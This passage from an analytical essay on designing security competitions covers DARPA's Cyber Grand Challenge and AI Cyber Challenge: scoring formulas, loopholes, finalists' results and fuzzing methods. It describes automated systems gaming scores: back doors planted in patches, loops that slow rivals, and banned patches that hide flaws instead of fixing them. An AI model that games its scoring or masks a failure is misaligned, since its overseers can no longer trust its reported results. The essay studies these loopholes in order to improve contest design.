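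"About 25 security flaws" would be an inaccurate description of the bugs. Some of the projects had fixed them before Ada Logics got to them, probably because teams had already given the projects new harnesses that exposed the same problems. OSS-Fuzz had already found one bug that its project had not yet fixed. Other bugs were not what the project regards as security problems. Apache POI, a Java library that reads Microsoft Office files, publishes a threat model, which lists the dangers its developers undertake to guard against. In it, the developers tell users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". An exception is Java's signal that something has gone wrong, and POI's developers leave it to the program using the library to catch the signal and carry on. They therefore don't consider it a vulnerability when a malformed spreadsheet makes POI raise an exception.

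This affects how to read the totals, because PDFBox and POI account for 13 of the 25 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, and most of the Java flaws exhaust memory or overflow the stack. AIxCC's referee could detect that a program had stopped, but it had no access to the maintainers' view of whether that mattered. Woeste suggests that a CRS should read a project's documentation before reporting anything. This would have taken the finalists little extra work, since their language models could already read documentation.

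Disclosing the bugs took a lot of human work. Ada Logics, the contest's organisers and all seven teams did several rounds of testing so that maintainers, who already receive many worthless automated reports, would get only confirmed ones. In several cases they sent a machine-written patch with the bug report. An organiser who uses real software should budget for this work from the start.

### Toy, staged or real

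A toy environment suits a contest whose methods barely exist yet. For the drone that must keep two metres from people, the environment might model the drone as a single point moving in a steady wind, which would let a small team attempt a proof within months. A toy environment has gone wrong when entries depend on what its designer left out. Snapshots are one example, and a proof method that works only because the wind never changes would be another. The organisers can check for this with little effort by holding back a few realistic cases and running the leading entries on them unscored.

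A staged contest starts with a simplified environment and adds back the missing features of real code in an order announced in advance. DARPA did not quite do this in either contest. The CGC required stronger evidence in the final than in the qualifying event but used the simplified DECREE environment throughout. AIxCC held three unscored rounds before its final, each with more challenges and larger budgets than the last. These rounds exposed faults in the teams' and the organisers' systems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

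For the drone, the stages might add gusts, then faulty sensors, then moving people. If the organisers add only one feature at each stage and scores collapse, they know which feature caused it. The plan has failed if teams start again with new tools at each stage, because they will have learned little in the early rounds that they can use later.

Using real systems makes sense once simple methods work on some of them. The warning sign is that entries fail for reasons unrelated to what the contest is meant to test, such as a full disk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter a basic system of their own for comparison and plan logging that will show why an entry failed. If the basic system beats elaborate ones, the contest is mostly measuring reliability.

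The other warning sign is that the software's maintainers reject the findings. An organiser can reduce that risk by agreeing with them beforehand on what counts as a failure and writing that definition into the rules. In AIxCC, a rule based on POI's threat model would have excluded its harmless exceptions before any system searched for them.

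## Writing the scoring rule and looking for ways to game it

In each contest, DARPA measured several abilities and combined the measurements into a single total that decided the prizes. It multiplied them in the CGC and mostly added them in the AIxCC final. Under both scoring rules, teams found ways to raise their own scores or lower their rivals' without making any software safer.

### Three terms multiplied together

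For each program in the CGC, the rule was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured whether a repaired program still worked and ran efficiently. Security measured how well it withstood attacks. Evaluation, despite its name, measured whether the machine could attack the program itself. Price and colleagues define the terms differently for the two events:

| Term | Qualifying event (2015) | Final (2016) |
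|---|---|---|
| Availability | The lower of a functionality score and a performance score, each from 0 to 1 | The same, but 0 in any round in which a team replaced the program |
| Security | 0 if the program blocked no reference PoV, otherwise 1 + ½(R + C) | 2 if no rival's PoV succeeded, otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 2 for a working PoV, otherwise 1 | 1 + (rivals successfully attacked ÷ all rivals) |

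R is the share of reference PoVs that the repaired program blocked. C is 1 if the program also blocked every PoV from the other teams, and 0 otherwise.

The performance score depended on the worst of three overheads: extra memory, extra processor time and a quarter of any extra file size. Suppose a repaired program used 8% more memory and 12% more processor time, and its file was 40% larger. The overheads would be 8%, 12% and 10%, and only the 12% would count. In the qualifying event, an overhead of up to 10% did not lower the score, and an overhead of 100% brought it down to 0. In the final, the threshold was 5%, and elapsed time also counted.

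The designers multiplied the terms so that a machine could not win by excelling at only one of them. If they had added the terms, a team could have returned the original flawed program with a working PoV and still collected points for availability and evaluation. Under the qualifying rule, such a team's security term was 0, which made its whole score 0.

The designers looked for loopholes by calculating what four simple strategies would score on one program. For the final, they assumed a single opponent that did nothing.

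| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final | Idle opponent in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: perfect repair and a working PoV | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defence only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offence only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the terms of a score forces all-round ability only if the terms can fall to 0. In the final, security and evaluation could not fall below 1, so a machine could neglect either and keep at least half of the score it would otherwise have earned. A perfect defence earned no more than doing nothing. Offence alone earned as much as a balanced strategy, although Price and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the victim copies the attack from its network traffic and sends it back.

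### Doing nothing would have come third

The organisers multiplied each product in the final by 100, so a machine could earn up to 400 points per program per round. The blogger fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's released scoring data to calculate what a machine would have earned by leaving every program alone. With perfect availability and no attacks of its own, it would have earned 100 points for a program in any round when some machine's PoV succeeded against a rival's copy, and 200 points otherwise.

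| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Doing nothing* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |
| *Theoretical maximum* | *568,800* |

An idle machine would have finished third and won $750,000, ahead of five of the seven real machines. Mayhem built its entire lead over the idle machine in the first 39 rounds. In the last 57 rounds it scored 385 points fewer than the idle machine would have, partly because for about the last 30 rounds it received data too late to act on it.

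The totals show why activity scored so badly. The final had 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round), and an attack succeeded in only 259 of them, or 18%. A machine that blocked every attack but made none of its own needed an average availability above 91% to beat an idle one. Replacing a program made it unavailable for a full round, so a single replacement lowered the average to 93% for a program in play for 15 rounds, before counting any slowdown or broken feature.

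A machine could limit this loss by waiting for an attack before it replaced a program. On a program worth two points a round, a machine that waited lost nothing unless an attack succeeded, in which case it lost one point in the round of the attack and two in the round of the replacement. Replacing the program in advance always lost two points. If the repairs worked perfectly, replacing in advance was therefore worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack was above two-thirds. If the machine had taken an extra round to notice the attack, the threshold would have been one-half. Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, yet one team's machine replaced all but three of its programs.

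fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation takes the organisers' scores on trust, without a full audit. It also misses any PoV that failed because all the rivals had already repaired the program, although it would have worked against a machine that repaired nothing. The second caveat could change the ranking. With 41 more program-rounds in which such an attack worked, the idle machine would have dropped behind Mechanical Phish to fourth place. An idle machine would also have been an easy target, which would have raised its rivals' scores. "About third" is therefore safer than "third", but the idle machine would still have beaten several real ones unless the calculation missed a great many attacks.

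fuzyll's explanation is that the final had dropped the reference PoVs. In the qualifying event, a machine that repaired nothing failed against the organisers' own attacks and scored 0. In the final, it lost points only if a rival found the flaw. Price and colleagues say they dropped the reference PoVs because these would probably have stopped working once teams began to change their programs. This is a reasonable worry, since a cosmetic change can break an attack without fixing the flaw. But the reference PoVs would have kept working against an idle machine, which never changed anything. The designers later concluded that keeping them might have encouraged more defence and shown the machines' repair skills better.

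fuzyll still considers the game well designed and blames the result on the difficulty of the task and the immaturity of the machines. That is partly right. If some attack had succeeded on every program in every round, doing nothing would have earned only 142,200 points. But it also means that the reward for idleness depended on how good the other entrants were, which the organisers could not know in advance.

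### Strategies the designers did not want

Many CGC programs were so small that a repair using one extra page of memory might reduce availability to 0, so the organisers padded every program with the PDF file and the code that read it. Teams removed this padding and used the saved space and time for generic defences, which make many attacks harder without correcting the flaw. The designers had written the performance term partly to discourage such defences, because they wanted machines to find and correct the flaw. They concluded that a performance penalty alone cannot force targeted repairs on small programs.

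Other strategies targeted rivals. The unreachable decoy flaw worked because the contest's hardware and common analysis tools handled one processor instruction, `cpuid`, differently. Several teams also hid back doors in their repaired programs. Each machine could download and reuse its rivals' repairs, and a back door would have let the original author break into the copy. The organisers had expected back doors and saw some benefit in them, since they discouraged copying. No machine reused a program with a back door.

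One team's PoVs scored and then sent the victim's program into an infinite loop. The loop used processor time on the computer that ran the victim's other programs, so it could lower their availability too. DARPA had limited the number of attacks to prevent this kind of overload, but one successful attack was enough to start a loop. Price and colleagues did not measure the damage, but they think the method could have worked because at least two teams seriously slowed their own services with faulty repairs.

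The scoring rule didn't penalize failed attacks, so there was no reason to limit them. They even helped a little, because they gave opponents more traffic to analyse and could hide a real attack. But at least twice, the machine that guessed secret bytes at random replaced a working PoV with guesses and stopped scoring.

DARPA tried to prevent gaming by keeping the details of the performance measure secret. Teams could submit programs to practice events, and later to an automated "sparring partner", and see the resulting scores. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave teams the basic formula but warned that the measurements at the events would be more precise than those it described. Price and colleagues report that some teams worked out the wrong formula as a result. The designers had wanted the measure to encourage small, efficient repairs, which it could not do if teams misunderstood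 it. The secrecy also failed to prevent gaming, since teams discovered during testing that they could remove the PDF.

### How AIxCC added up points

DARPA still multiplied terms together to score the AIxCC semifinal. Its *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) combines discovery and repair points, then multiplies the result by a diversity term and an accuracy term. The guide cites the CGC designers' article and says teams should work on finding and repairing flaws, not on defeating the scoring algorithm.

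The diversity term ran from 1 to 2 and rose with the number of different kinds of flaw a machine found and patched. Because the formula used logarithms, the first kind counted most. With seven kinds to find, the first added 0.17 to the multiplier and the seventh added 0.03. The accuracy term fell as a machine's rejected submissions accumulated over the whole event.

A machine in the semifinal could patch only flaws for which it had already submitted a PoV. Zhang and colleagues report that this held back systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. For the final, DARPA dropped the requirement and the diversity term, and gave separate points for each task. The rule for each challenge was:

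challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (PoV points + patch points + verdict points + bundle points)

DARPA set the maximum at 2 points for a PoV, 6 for a patch and 1 for a correct verdict on a bug report. DARPA (2025) described the higher weight for patches as a way of giving priority to repair. Each of these values was multiplied by a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

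The factor fell from 1.0 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. A machine had 12 hours to search a whole project and six to examine a set of recent changes. For a verdict on a bug report, timing began when DARPA sent the report.

The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of a machine's counted submissions that were accurate. For example, a patch that built correctly but failed the functionality tests did not count either way, because developers often revise a patch after a failed test.

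A correct bundle that linked a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value, plus 3 points if it also linked them to a bug report. A bundle that linked a bug report to only one of them earned 1 point for a PoV or 2 for a patch. If any link was wrong, the machine lost points instead.

Suppose a machine submits a PoV immediately, for 2 points, and a correct patch halfway through, when the time factor is 0.75, for 4.5 points. If it correctly bundles the two, it earns half their combined score of 6.5, or 3.25, for a total of 9.75. If the PoV and patch are both valid but do not belong together, the machine loses 3.25 instead, leaving 3.25 before the accuracy multiplier.

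The next table shows how the 9.75 points change if the machine also makes wrong submissions on the same challenge. Its three accurate submissions are the PoV, the patch and the bundle.

| Wrong submissions | Share accurate | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 9.71 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.974 | 9.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 9.14 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.802 | 7.82 |
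| 12 | 20% | 0.590 | 5.76 |
| 27 | 10% | 0.344 | 3.35 |

The first mistake loses 0.04 points, while a correct patch earns 3 points even at the deadline. A single speculative patch would therefore raise the expected score if its chance of being right were better than about one in 80. The penalty becomes large only when a machine guesses repeatedly on the same challenge.

The penalty for a wrong bundle was also milder than it looked. Under DARPA's guide, the largest possible loss was 4 points, rather than the 7 given by Zhang and colleagues, because a wrong bundle lost its points for linking a bug report before its score was made negative. Seven of the final's eight wrong bundles were wrong because the patch didn't work. Such a patch had a value of 0, so the machine lost at most 1 point, half the value of its PoV.

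### How a mild penalty swapped second and third place

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written before the results and based on interviews with the teams, describes how each finalist planned to handle the accuracy penalty. Theori had built a mathematical model of the risk and would submit up to two speculative patches for every patch confirmed by a PoV. Team Atlanta had disabled the submission of patches without PoVs.

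Theori's policy looks sensible on the numbers above, since a machine with a PoV, a patch and a bundle would lose less than 3% of its score on that challenge even if both guesses were wrong. But Zhang and colleagues found that only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate. The wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, where the multiplier falls steeply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

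Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty, about 7% of its total, while Team Atlanta lost only 0.4. Theori finished behind Trail of Bits, 210.7 points to 219.4, and received $1.5 million. Without any penalties, it would have finished ahead by about 227 to 220 and received $3 million.

This was probably the right result given what DARPA wanted, since maintainers have to read every patch they receive. But Theori would have lost less if the same mistakes had been spread evenly over its challenges, so organisers should test a penalty on bursts of errors as well as on an average error rate.

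Duplicates caused more trouble. A second patch for the same flaw reduced accuracy, although a second PoV did not, because extra PoVs help to test patches. Two crashes with the same cause can look different, so a machine could submit two good patches and have one counted as an error. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) describes how the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug dealt with this. The team's machine tested each patch against the PoVs for other crashes. If two patches each stopped the other's crash, it treated them as duplicates and submitted only one.

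According to lkmidas, DARPA made its final rulings on duplicates and accuracy after the third practice round, so the team had to write the code that depended on them close to the deadline and could hardly test it. The second version of the scoring guide is dated 6 June 2025, 20 days before the scored round. Zhang and colleagues attribute the team's low patch score to a bug in its patch submission system, which may have been the same code.

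DARPA's scoring rule gave teams a reason to test each other's patches, because a patch earned points only if it stopped every PoV that any team had submitted for that flaw. Trail of Bits built a system to test its PoVs against patches, and planned to submit those that might break its rivals' patches. Unlike an infinite loop, a PoV that breaks a rival's patch improves the scoring, because it shows that the patch has not fully fixed the flaw.

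For some forms of cheating, DARPA relied on bans and audits after the round. It banned "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. In its example, a program releases the same block of memory twice, and a machine "fixes" this by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The patched program might pass its tests and then slowly run out of memory in use. The CGC's performance term could have penalised such a patch automatically if the extra memory use showed up during testing. Trail of Bits had asked DARPA to include a performance term in AIxCC, but DARPA considered performance only for unscored recognition in the final.

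### Testing a rule before the contest

The designer should first list the strategies that would defeat the purpose of the contest. An entrant might do nothing, do only the easiest task, guess at random, flood the referee with submissions or sabotage a rival. For the drone that must stay two metres from people, an entrant could prove that a drone that never takes off is safe. Another could prove a claim that covers only winds that cannot occur, which would be true but worthless. Price and colleagues recommend this exercise and made several changes because of it, including the rule that a machine in the qualifying event had to block at least one reference PoV.

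The designer should then score every strategy on the list against both weak and strong opponents. The CGC designers had calculated that an idle machine would earn 2 points out of 4 on a program nobody could attack, but they did so for a two-player game, where this looked harmless. A simulation with seven imperfect machines and few successful attacks would have shown that an idle machine could win a prize. For the drone, the designer could multiply the score for the proof by a score for how many useful flights the drone completes, so that a drone that never took off would score 0.

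The size of penalties also needs checking at this stage. AIxCC's multiplier could reduce a score but not make it negative, which suits a contest where a wrong patch wastes someone's time. A false claim of safety is more serious, and the verification contests SV-COMP and VNN-COMP subtract points for wrong answers.

Once the rule has passed these tests, the organisers should publish it, including exactly what they will measure and how. DARPA invited public comment on its scoring rules for both contests, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the CGC and Trail of Bits for AIxCC. Publication makes loopholes easier to find, but it is better for competitors to report them during a comment period than to use them in the final. The organisers should finalise the rule before the last practice round, so that teams can test their systems under the rule that will decide the prizes.

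Finally, the organisers should run the same entries several times and compare the scores. The CGC's designers found elapsed time especially hard to measure consistently, because small differences in how the operating system scheduled programs could change the result for a short-running service. They got repeatable figures only after moving their infrastructure to FreeBSD, a different operating system, and tuning it carefully. The measure also discouraged teams from using network filters, since some were unsure how much time a filter would add. The designers now advise against using elapsed time at all. The closer the contest is likely to be, the less variation the organisers can accept. In AIxCC, second and third place were 4% apart, so a random error of that size could have decided who received an extra $1.5 million.

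## What the automated systems achieved

In both contests, automated systems found and repaired software flaws without human help or advance information about the flaws. It is harder to judge how well they performed, because the headline figures combine many teams' results and several of the best systems broke down partway through.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

According to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), the 28 teams in the CGC's qualifying event together found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs. Individual machines found flaws in far fewer. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Mechanical Phish crashed 42 programs and protected 49, enough to reach the final. It could protect programs it had not crashed because it applied general defences when it found no specific flaw.

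Conditions in the qualifying round were easier than in the final. An attack had only to crash the program, and team members could watch their machine and restart it, provided they learned nothing from the programs. Still, one weakness could eliminate a strong entrant. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a machine that was good at finding and patching flaws but had a "fatal flaw" and came ninth, two places too low to qualify. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues mention a team, possibly the same one, that crashed more programs than most but missed the final because its patches performed badly.

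According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's record, the Cyber Grand Challenge final ran for 96 rounds over nine hours and 12 minutes. Nobody could restart anything during it. The machines proved 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. Mechanical Phish broke into 15 programs and the next-best system broke into 11, yet Mechanical Phish finished third, behind Mayhem and Xandra. Rubeus, Galactica, Jima and Crspy followed, in that order.

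Shellphish had considered two policies for Mechanical Phish. It could install every patch as soon as it was ready, or wait until the machine had its own attack on the program, on the theory that rivals would soon have one too. The team chose the first policy a few hours before the start. When it later recalculated its score under the second, the result was about 0.5% above Mayhem's. Mechanical Phish, which had the most successful attacks, may therefore have lost the contest because of a late decision about when to install patches, though the margin is tiny and the recalculation could not account for how rivals would have reacted.

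Mayhem won even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest, as Dark Reading reported the next day. The round-by-round scores in *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) show that the crash reduced its lead only a little. From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem earned exactly what an idle machine would have earned. Yet over the last 30 rounds it outscored five of its six rivals. Only Xandra scored more, by about 1,700 points, and Mayhem finished 8,000 points ahead.

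Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, called the final "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed was possible. That is fair, because a few successes are enough to show that something can be done, though not how often it can be done or which machine was best at it.

### Mayhem against human teams

DEF CON, a large hacker convention, took place in Las Vegas that same week, and its organisers had arranged for the CGC's winner to enter their Capture the Flag contest. Mayhem was the first machine to play in it, according to DARPA. The human teams had to use DECREE and the CGC's game format so that Mayhem could take part.

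Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winner, PPP. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the contest, says Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

The small gap between Mayhem and the next team probably makes Mayhem look better than it was, since even an idle machine scores well under the CGC's rules. But speakers on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* say that technical problems held Mayhem back. They also recall that the CGC used something like a hundred programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON used perhaps a dozen. A machine's speed is less of an advantage when there are fewer programs to get through.

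Mechanical Phish also played, as an assistant to Shellphish's human team, which came tenth. It used people's inputs to a program as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the flaws the combined team found came from the machine building on people's work. The team did not also play without the machine, so nobody knows how many of those flaws its members would have found anyway.

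### From 37% to 86%

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, gives the combined results of all teams at the AIxCC semifinal and final. The table uses DARPA's later total of 63 planted flaws, not the 70 on the slides.

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
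| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

In the final, the teams identified 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of the identified ones, so DARPA's announcement is wrong to call the 68% a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". It makes the same mistake with the semifinal's 25%. As a share of the flaws found, patching improved only from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final, so most of the progress was in finding flaws.

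The two events were also very different. According to lkmidas, the semifinal took one day, with about four hours for each project, and budgets were hundreds of times smaller than in the final. The semifinal had no practice rounds and included the Linux kernel, which was left out of the final. Only the seven strongest teams reached the final, where each could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Better language models presumably helped too, but nobody can separate their effect from that of more money, time and practice.

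Many of the final's flaws were also easy to find. The Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd projects contained 21 of the 63 flaws, and Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers designed most of these to test patching and the handling of duplicates rather than discovery.

The 54 flaws are the combined total for all the competing systems. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts imply that Team Atlanta's winning system had 43 valid PoVs and 31 valid patches, including any for flaws that nobody had planted. Someone who ran only that system should therefore expect a rate noticeably below 86%. The 45-minute average patching time is also favourable, because it excludes flaws that nobody managed to patch.

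### What $152 paid for

DARPA's announcement puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". Carney's slides define this more narrowly, as the cost per success, where a success could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle. The slides also give total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each.

Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 accurate submissions once duplicates are removed. DARPA probably counted the duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, which alone would account for half of DARPA's total.

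Excluding duplicates, each success cost roughly $830. The teams spent about $3,600 for each of the 99 accurate patches, which is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants patches. Neither figure includes two years of salaries. A skilled engineer might well cost more than $3,600 per patch, but a budget of $152 per bug fix would be too low by a factor of more than 20.

### How the seven finalists placed

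The final scores below come from Zhang and colleagues. The numbers of valid PoVs and patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates they report.

| Team | Score | Valid PoVs | Valid patches | Spending | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,000 | Failed on all Apache POI challenges |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $40,000 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
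| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $32,000 | Stalled after the fourth phase; many wrong patches |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,000 | Many wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $58,000 | Wrong budget setting for language models |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $40,000 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $8,000 | Central scheduler ran out of memory |

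Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the differences in score. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause is the Wireshark challenge in the third phase, which was large enough to fill a machine's disk. Theori's system also seems not to have cleaned up properly after finishing tasks, since its logs show it still using language models on first-phase challenges during the third phase.

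Stopping early was especially damaging because the flaws designed to be easy to find came in the third phase or later. A system often only had to be running to score on them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran a standard fuzzer and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

Accuracy was the other main factor. Theori would have finished second if it had not submitted wrong patches. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points for wrong patches but would have finished fourth with or without them.

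42-b3yond-6ug had almost as many valid PoVs as the winner, Team Atlanta, but only three valid patches. If it had turned PoVs into patches at Team Atlanta's rate, it would have had about 30 patches and finished second, but nobody can say whether its patches were good enough for that. Team member lkmidas says the team put stability ahead of new ideas because build errors had left it with no points on some semifinal challenges.

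Zhang and colleagues published their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Many of the authors had competed for Team Atlanta, and others came from two rival teams and from Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. They therefore had a stake in how the result looked. But they attributed Team Atlanta's victory to its system continuing to run, which is a more modest explanation than better methods, and the scores in each phase support it.

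### Why the ranking is weak evidence about methods

A high score shows that something in a system worked, but a low score could result from poor methods, a system failure or a bad choice of strategy by the team. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these causes.

The scores of Trail of Bits and Theori provide no evidence about whether fixed steps work better than giving language models more freedom. Trail of Bits broke the work into fixed steps and avoided the most expensive reasoning models, while Theori gave language models more freedom than any other finalist did. Trail of Bits finished 8.7 points ahead, but both systems stalled at different times, and Theori would have been ahead without its accuracy penalty.

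Team Atlanta's winning system is also hard to learn from. It contained eight patching agents and stopped work on a flaw as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks, so we can't tell from the team's score whether it needed all eight. Shellphish's system had 53 components, and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain used 23 strategies.

Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher, but the spending may not explain the scores. A more reliable system would have run for longer, which could have raised both its spending and its score. Theori scored the most points per dollar spent, and Team Atlanta came third.

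Logs might have settled some of these questions, but the organisers received only incomplete ones. DARPA had designed the logging to monitor the event and support scoring, not to explain failures afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer their account of the Wireshark breakdown only as the most likely hypothesis.

### What a designer should record

*Baseline entrants* are the cheapest improvement. After the event, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer and two patching agents on the final's flaws. This took 8,906 processor-hours, about $340 in language model charges and two person-weeks of checking patches by hand, a small cost beside the $359,000 the teams spent. An organiser could enter such a system in the contest, together with one that does nothing. Entering an unchanged semifinal system with the final's budget would also have shown how much of the rise from 37% to 86% came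 from more money and time.

The competition should require every team to provide complete traces. For each task, the trace should show whether the system set it up successfully, how much memory and disk space remained, what each component tried, and why the system submitted or discarded each result. Teams may want to protect their methods, so the organisers could keep the traces sealed until the prizes have been awarded. For the drone that must stay two metres from people, the trace should distinguish a proof attempt that ran out of time from one that found a wind in which the drone would break that limit. Both would score nothing, so the score alone would not show whether the team needs a faster prover or a safer drone.

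An *ablation* is a repeat run with one component switched off. Running Team Atlanta's system eight more times, each time without a different one of its patching agents, would show how much each agent contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not run ablations on the seven finalists' systems because the systems were large, very different from one another and expensive to run. Ablations have since become harder. Chin, Kim and colleagues report in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems, although their code is public, are largely unusable outside their original teams because each depends on contest cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. They have built a framework for running the systems' techniques on local machines.

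An organiser can avoid most of that work by requiring entries to run on ordinary computers and by reserving money for ablations right after the final, while the infrastructure and the same language models are still available. Some of that money should pay for rerunning the full systems unchanged, because DARPA ran each scored final only once and nobody knows whether Trail of Bits would have beaten Theori a second time.

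## Why fuzzing, symbolic execution and language models beat formal proof

Researchers have tested individual methods on the contests' own programs, which compares the methods more fairly than the final rankings do. Searching for an input that triggers a flaw gave the best results. The leading teams' published designs made little use of formal proof. The rules gave no points for it, and automatic proof also worked poorly on programs like these, so changing the rules would remove only one of the two obstacles.

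### The fuzzing loop

At least four CGC teams used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer by Michal Zalewski of Google, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, GrammaTech's account of the machine that came second. AFL takes an input from a queue, changes it at random and runs the program on it, recording each transition from one block of code to the next. If the run includes a transition that no earlier input caused, AFL adds the changed input to the queue, to be changed again later. Otherwise AFL discards it.

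A loop could flood AFL's queue with inputs, since every extra pass might count as new behaviour. To prevent this, AFL groups inputs by roughly how many times the loop ran (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and keeps one from each group. A loop that can run a thousand times then adds about ten inputs instead of a thousand.

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen et al., 2016) illustrates the strength of fuzzing with a program that reads 100 characters and fails only if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. The fuzzer AFL groups inputs by roughly how many times they run each part of the code. An input with more Bs can fall into a new group, so AFL keeps it and builds on it. Symbolic execution has to consider both B and not-B for every character, which makes 2^100 cases.

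AFL does much worse on a test for one exact 32-bit number. The program behaves the same whether a guess has 31 correct bits or none, so AFL can't find the number by improving partly correct guesses. The fuzzer in Trail of Bits' machine typically ran a program about a million times an hour. At that speed, one copy of the fuzzer guessing at random would need about six months on average to hit the number.

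### How Driller alternates the two methods

Driller, the hybrid tool from Shellphish's members, combines AFL with the symbolic engine angr. Suppose the program with the 25 Bs also demands the right 32-bit number before it fails. Driller works through it like this:

1. AFL finds inputs with 25 Bs but can't get past the number. After a set amount of mutation without a new transition, Driller treats AFL as stuck.
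2. angr runs the program symbolically on one of AFL's inputs, with every byte fixed at its actual value. Each branch can then go only one way, so angr follows one path instead of 2^100.
3. At each branch, angr checks whether any input has taken the other side. At the test of the number, none has.
4. angr releases the fixed bytes, keeps the conditions it has collected along the path and adds the condition that the number is right. The solver returns an input with 25 Bs and the right number.
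5. AFL adds this input to its queue and starts mutating it to explore the code beyond the test.

Stephens and colleagues ran each method for up to 24 hours on each of 126 programs from the CGC's qualifying event. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, fuzzing alone crashed 68, and Driller, which combines the two, crashed 77. The fuzzer, AFL, got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs it failed to crash. The symbolic execution engine, angr, produced new inputs for 13 of those 41, and these led to nine more crashes.

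In those 13 programs, angr's tracing accounted for only 15% of the transitions that Driller found. AFL found another 57% by mutating angr's inputs, so most of the gain came from fuzzing the code that angr had made reachable.

Rawat, Jain and colleagues, in *VUzzer* (2017), took the same figures, 13 successes in 41 attempts, as evidence that symbolic execution scales poorly. They were presenting a rival tool, which observes which input bytes a program compares with which values, then puts those values in those positions without calling a solver. On the audio player mpg321, it found 300 distinct crashes with 23,000 inputs, while AFL found 19 with 883,000.

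Both readings are fair. Nine extra crashes are valuable in a contest, but 28 of the stuck programs, about two-thirds, stayed stuck even on an operating system that suited symbolic execution unusually well. The figures do not show why. Stephens and colleagues stopped each trace after an hour or at 4 gigabytes of memory, so some of those programs might have needed only more time or memory.

*(State of) The Art of War*, by Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, tested a wider range of methods on the same programs. Every method except the fuzzer was built on angr.

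| Method | Real flaws | False alarms | Produces an input to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 | Yes |
| The same, combined with path merging | 23 | 0 | Yes |
| Fuzzing (AFL) | 68 | 0 | Yes |
| Driller | 77 | 0 | Yes |
| Value-set analysis | 27 | 130 | No |
| Symbolic execution of each function separately | 25 | 346 | No |

Path merging treats several paths as one, which reduces their number but gives the solver much more complicated formulas. Value-set analysis works out the range of values that each memory access could involve, without running the program, and reports any access that might go out of bounds. A CGC machine could not score with such a report alone, even a correct one, because the report did not supply an input to submit.

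The low figure for symbolic execution does not apply to every engine. The version tested largely followed Mayhem's published design, but ForAllSecure spent two years extending Mayhem before it won the CGC, and much of that work went into the symbolic executor.

### Sharing inputs among more tools

Goodman and Dinaburg write that Trail of Bits' machine, Cyberdyne, had four services that exchanged inputs through a shared database. A fuzzer mutated inputs, a symbolic executor solved for new ones, and a *mixer* spliced existing ones together. The fourth, the *minset*, kept a small set of inputs that together covered as much code as possible, and the other three worked from that set.

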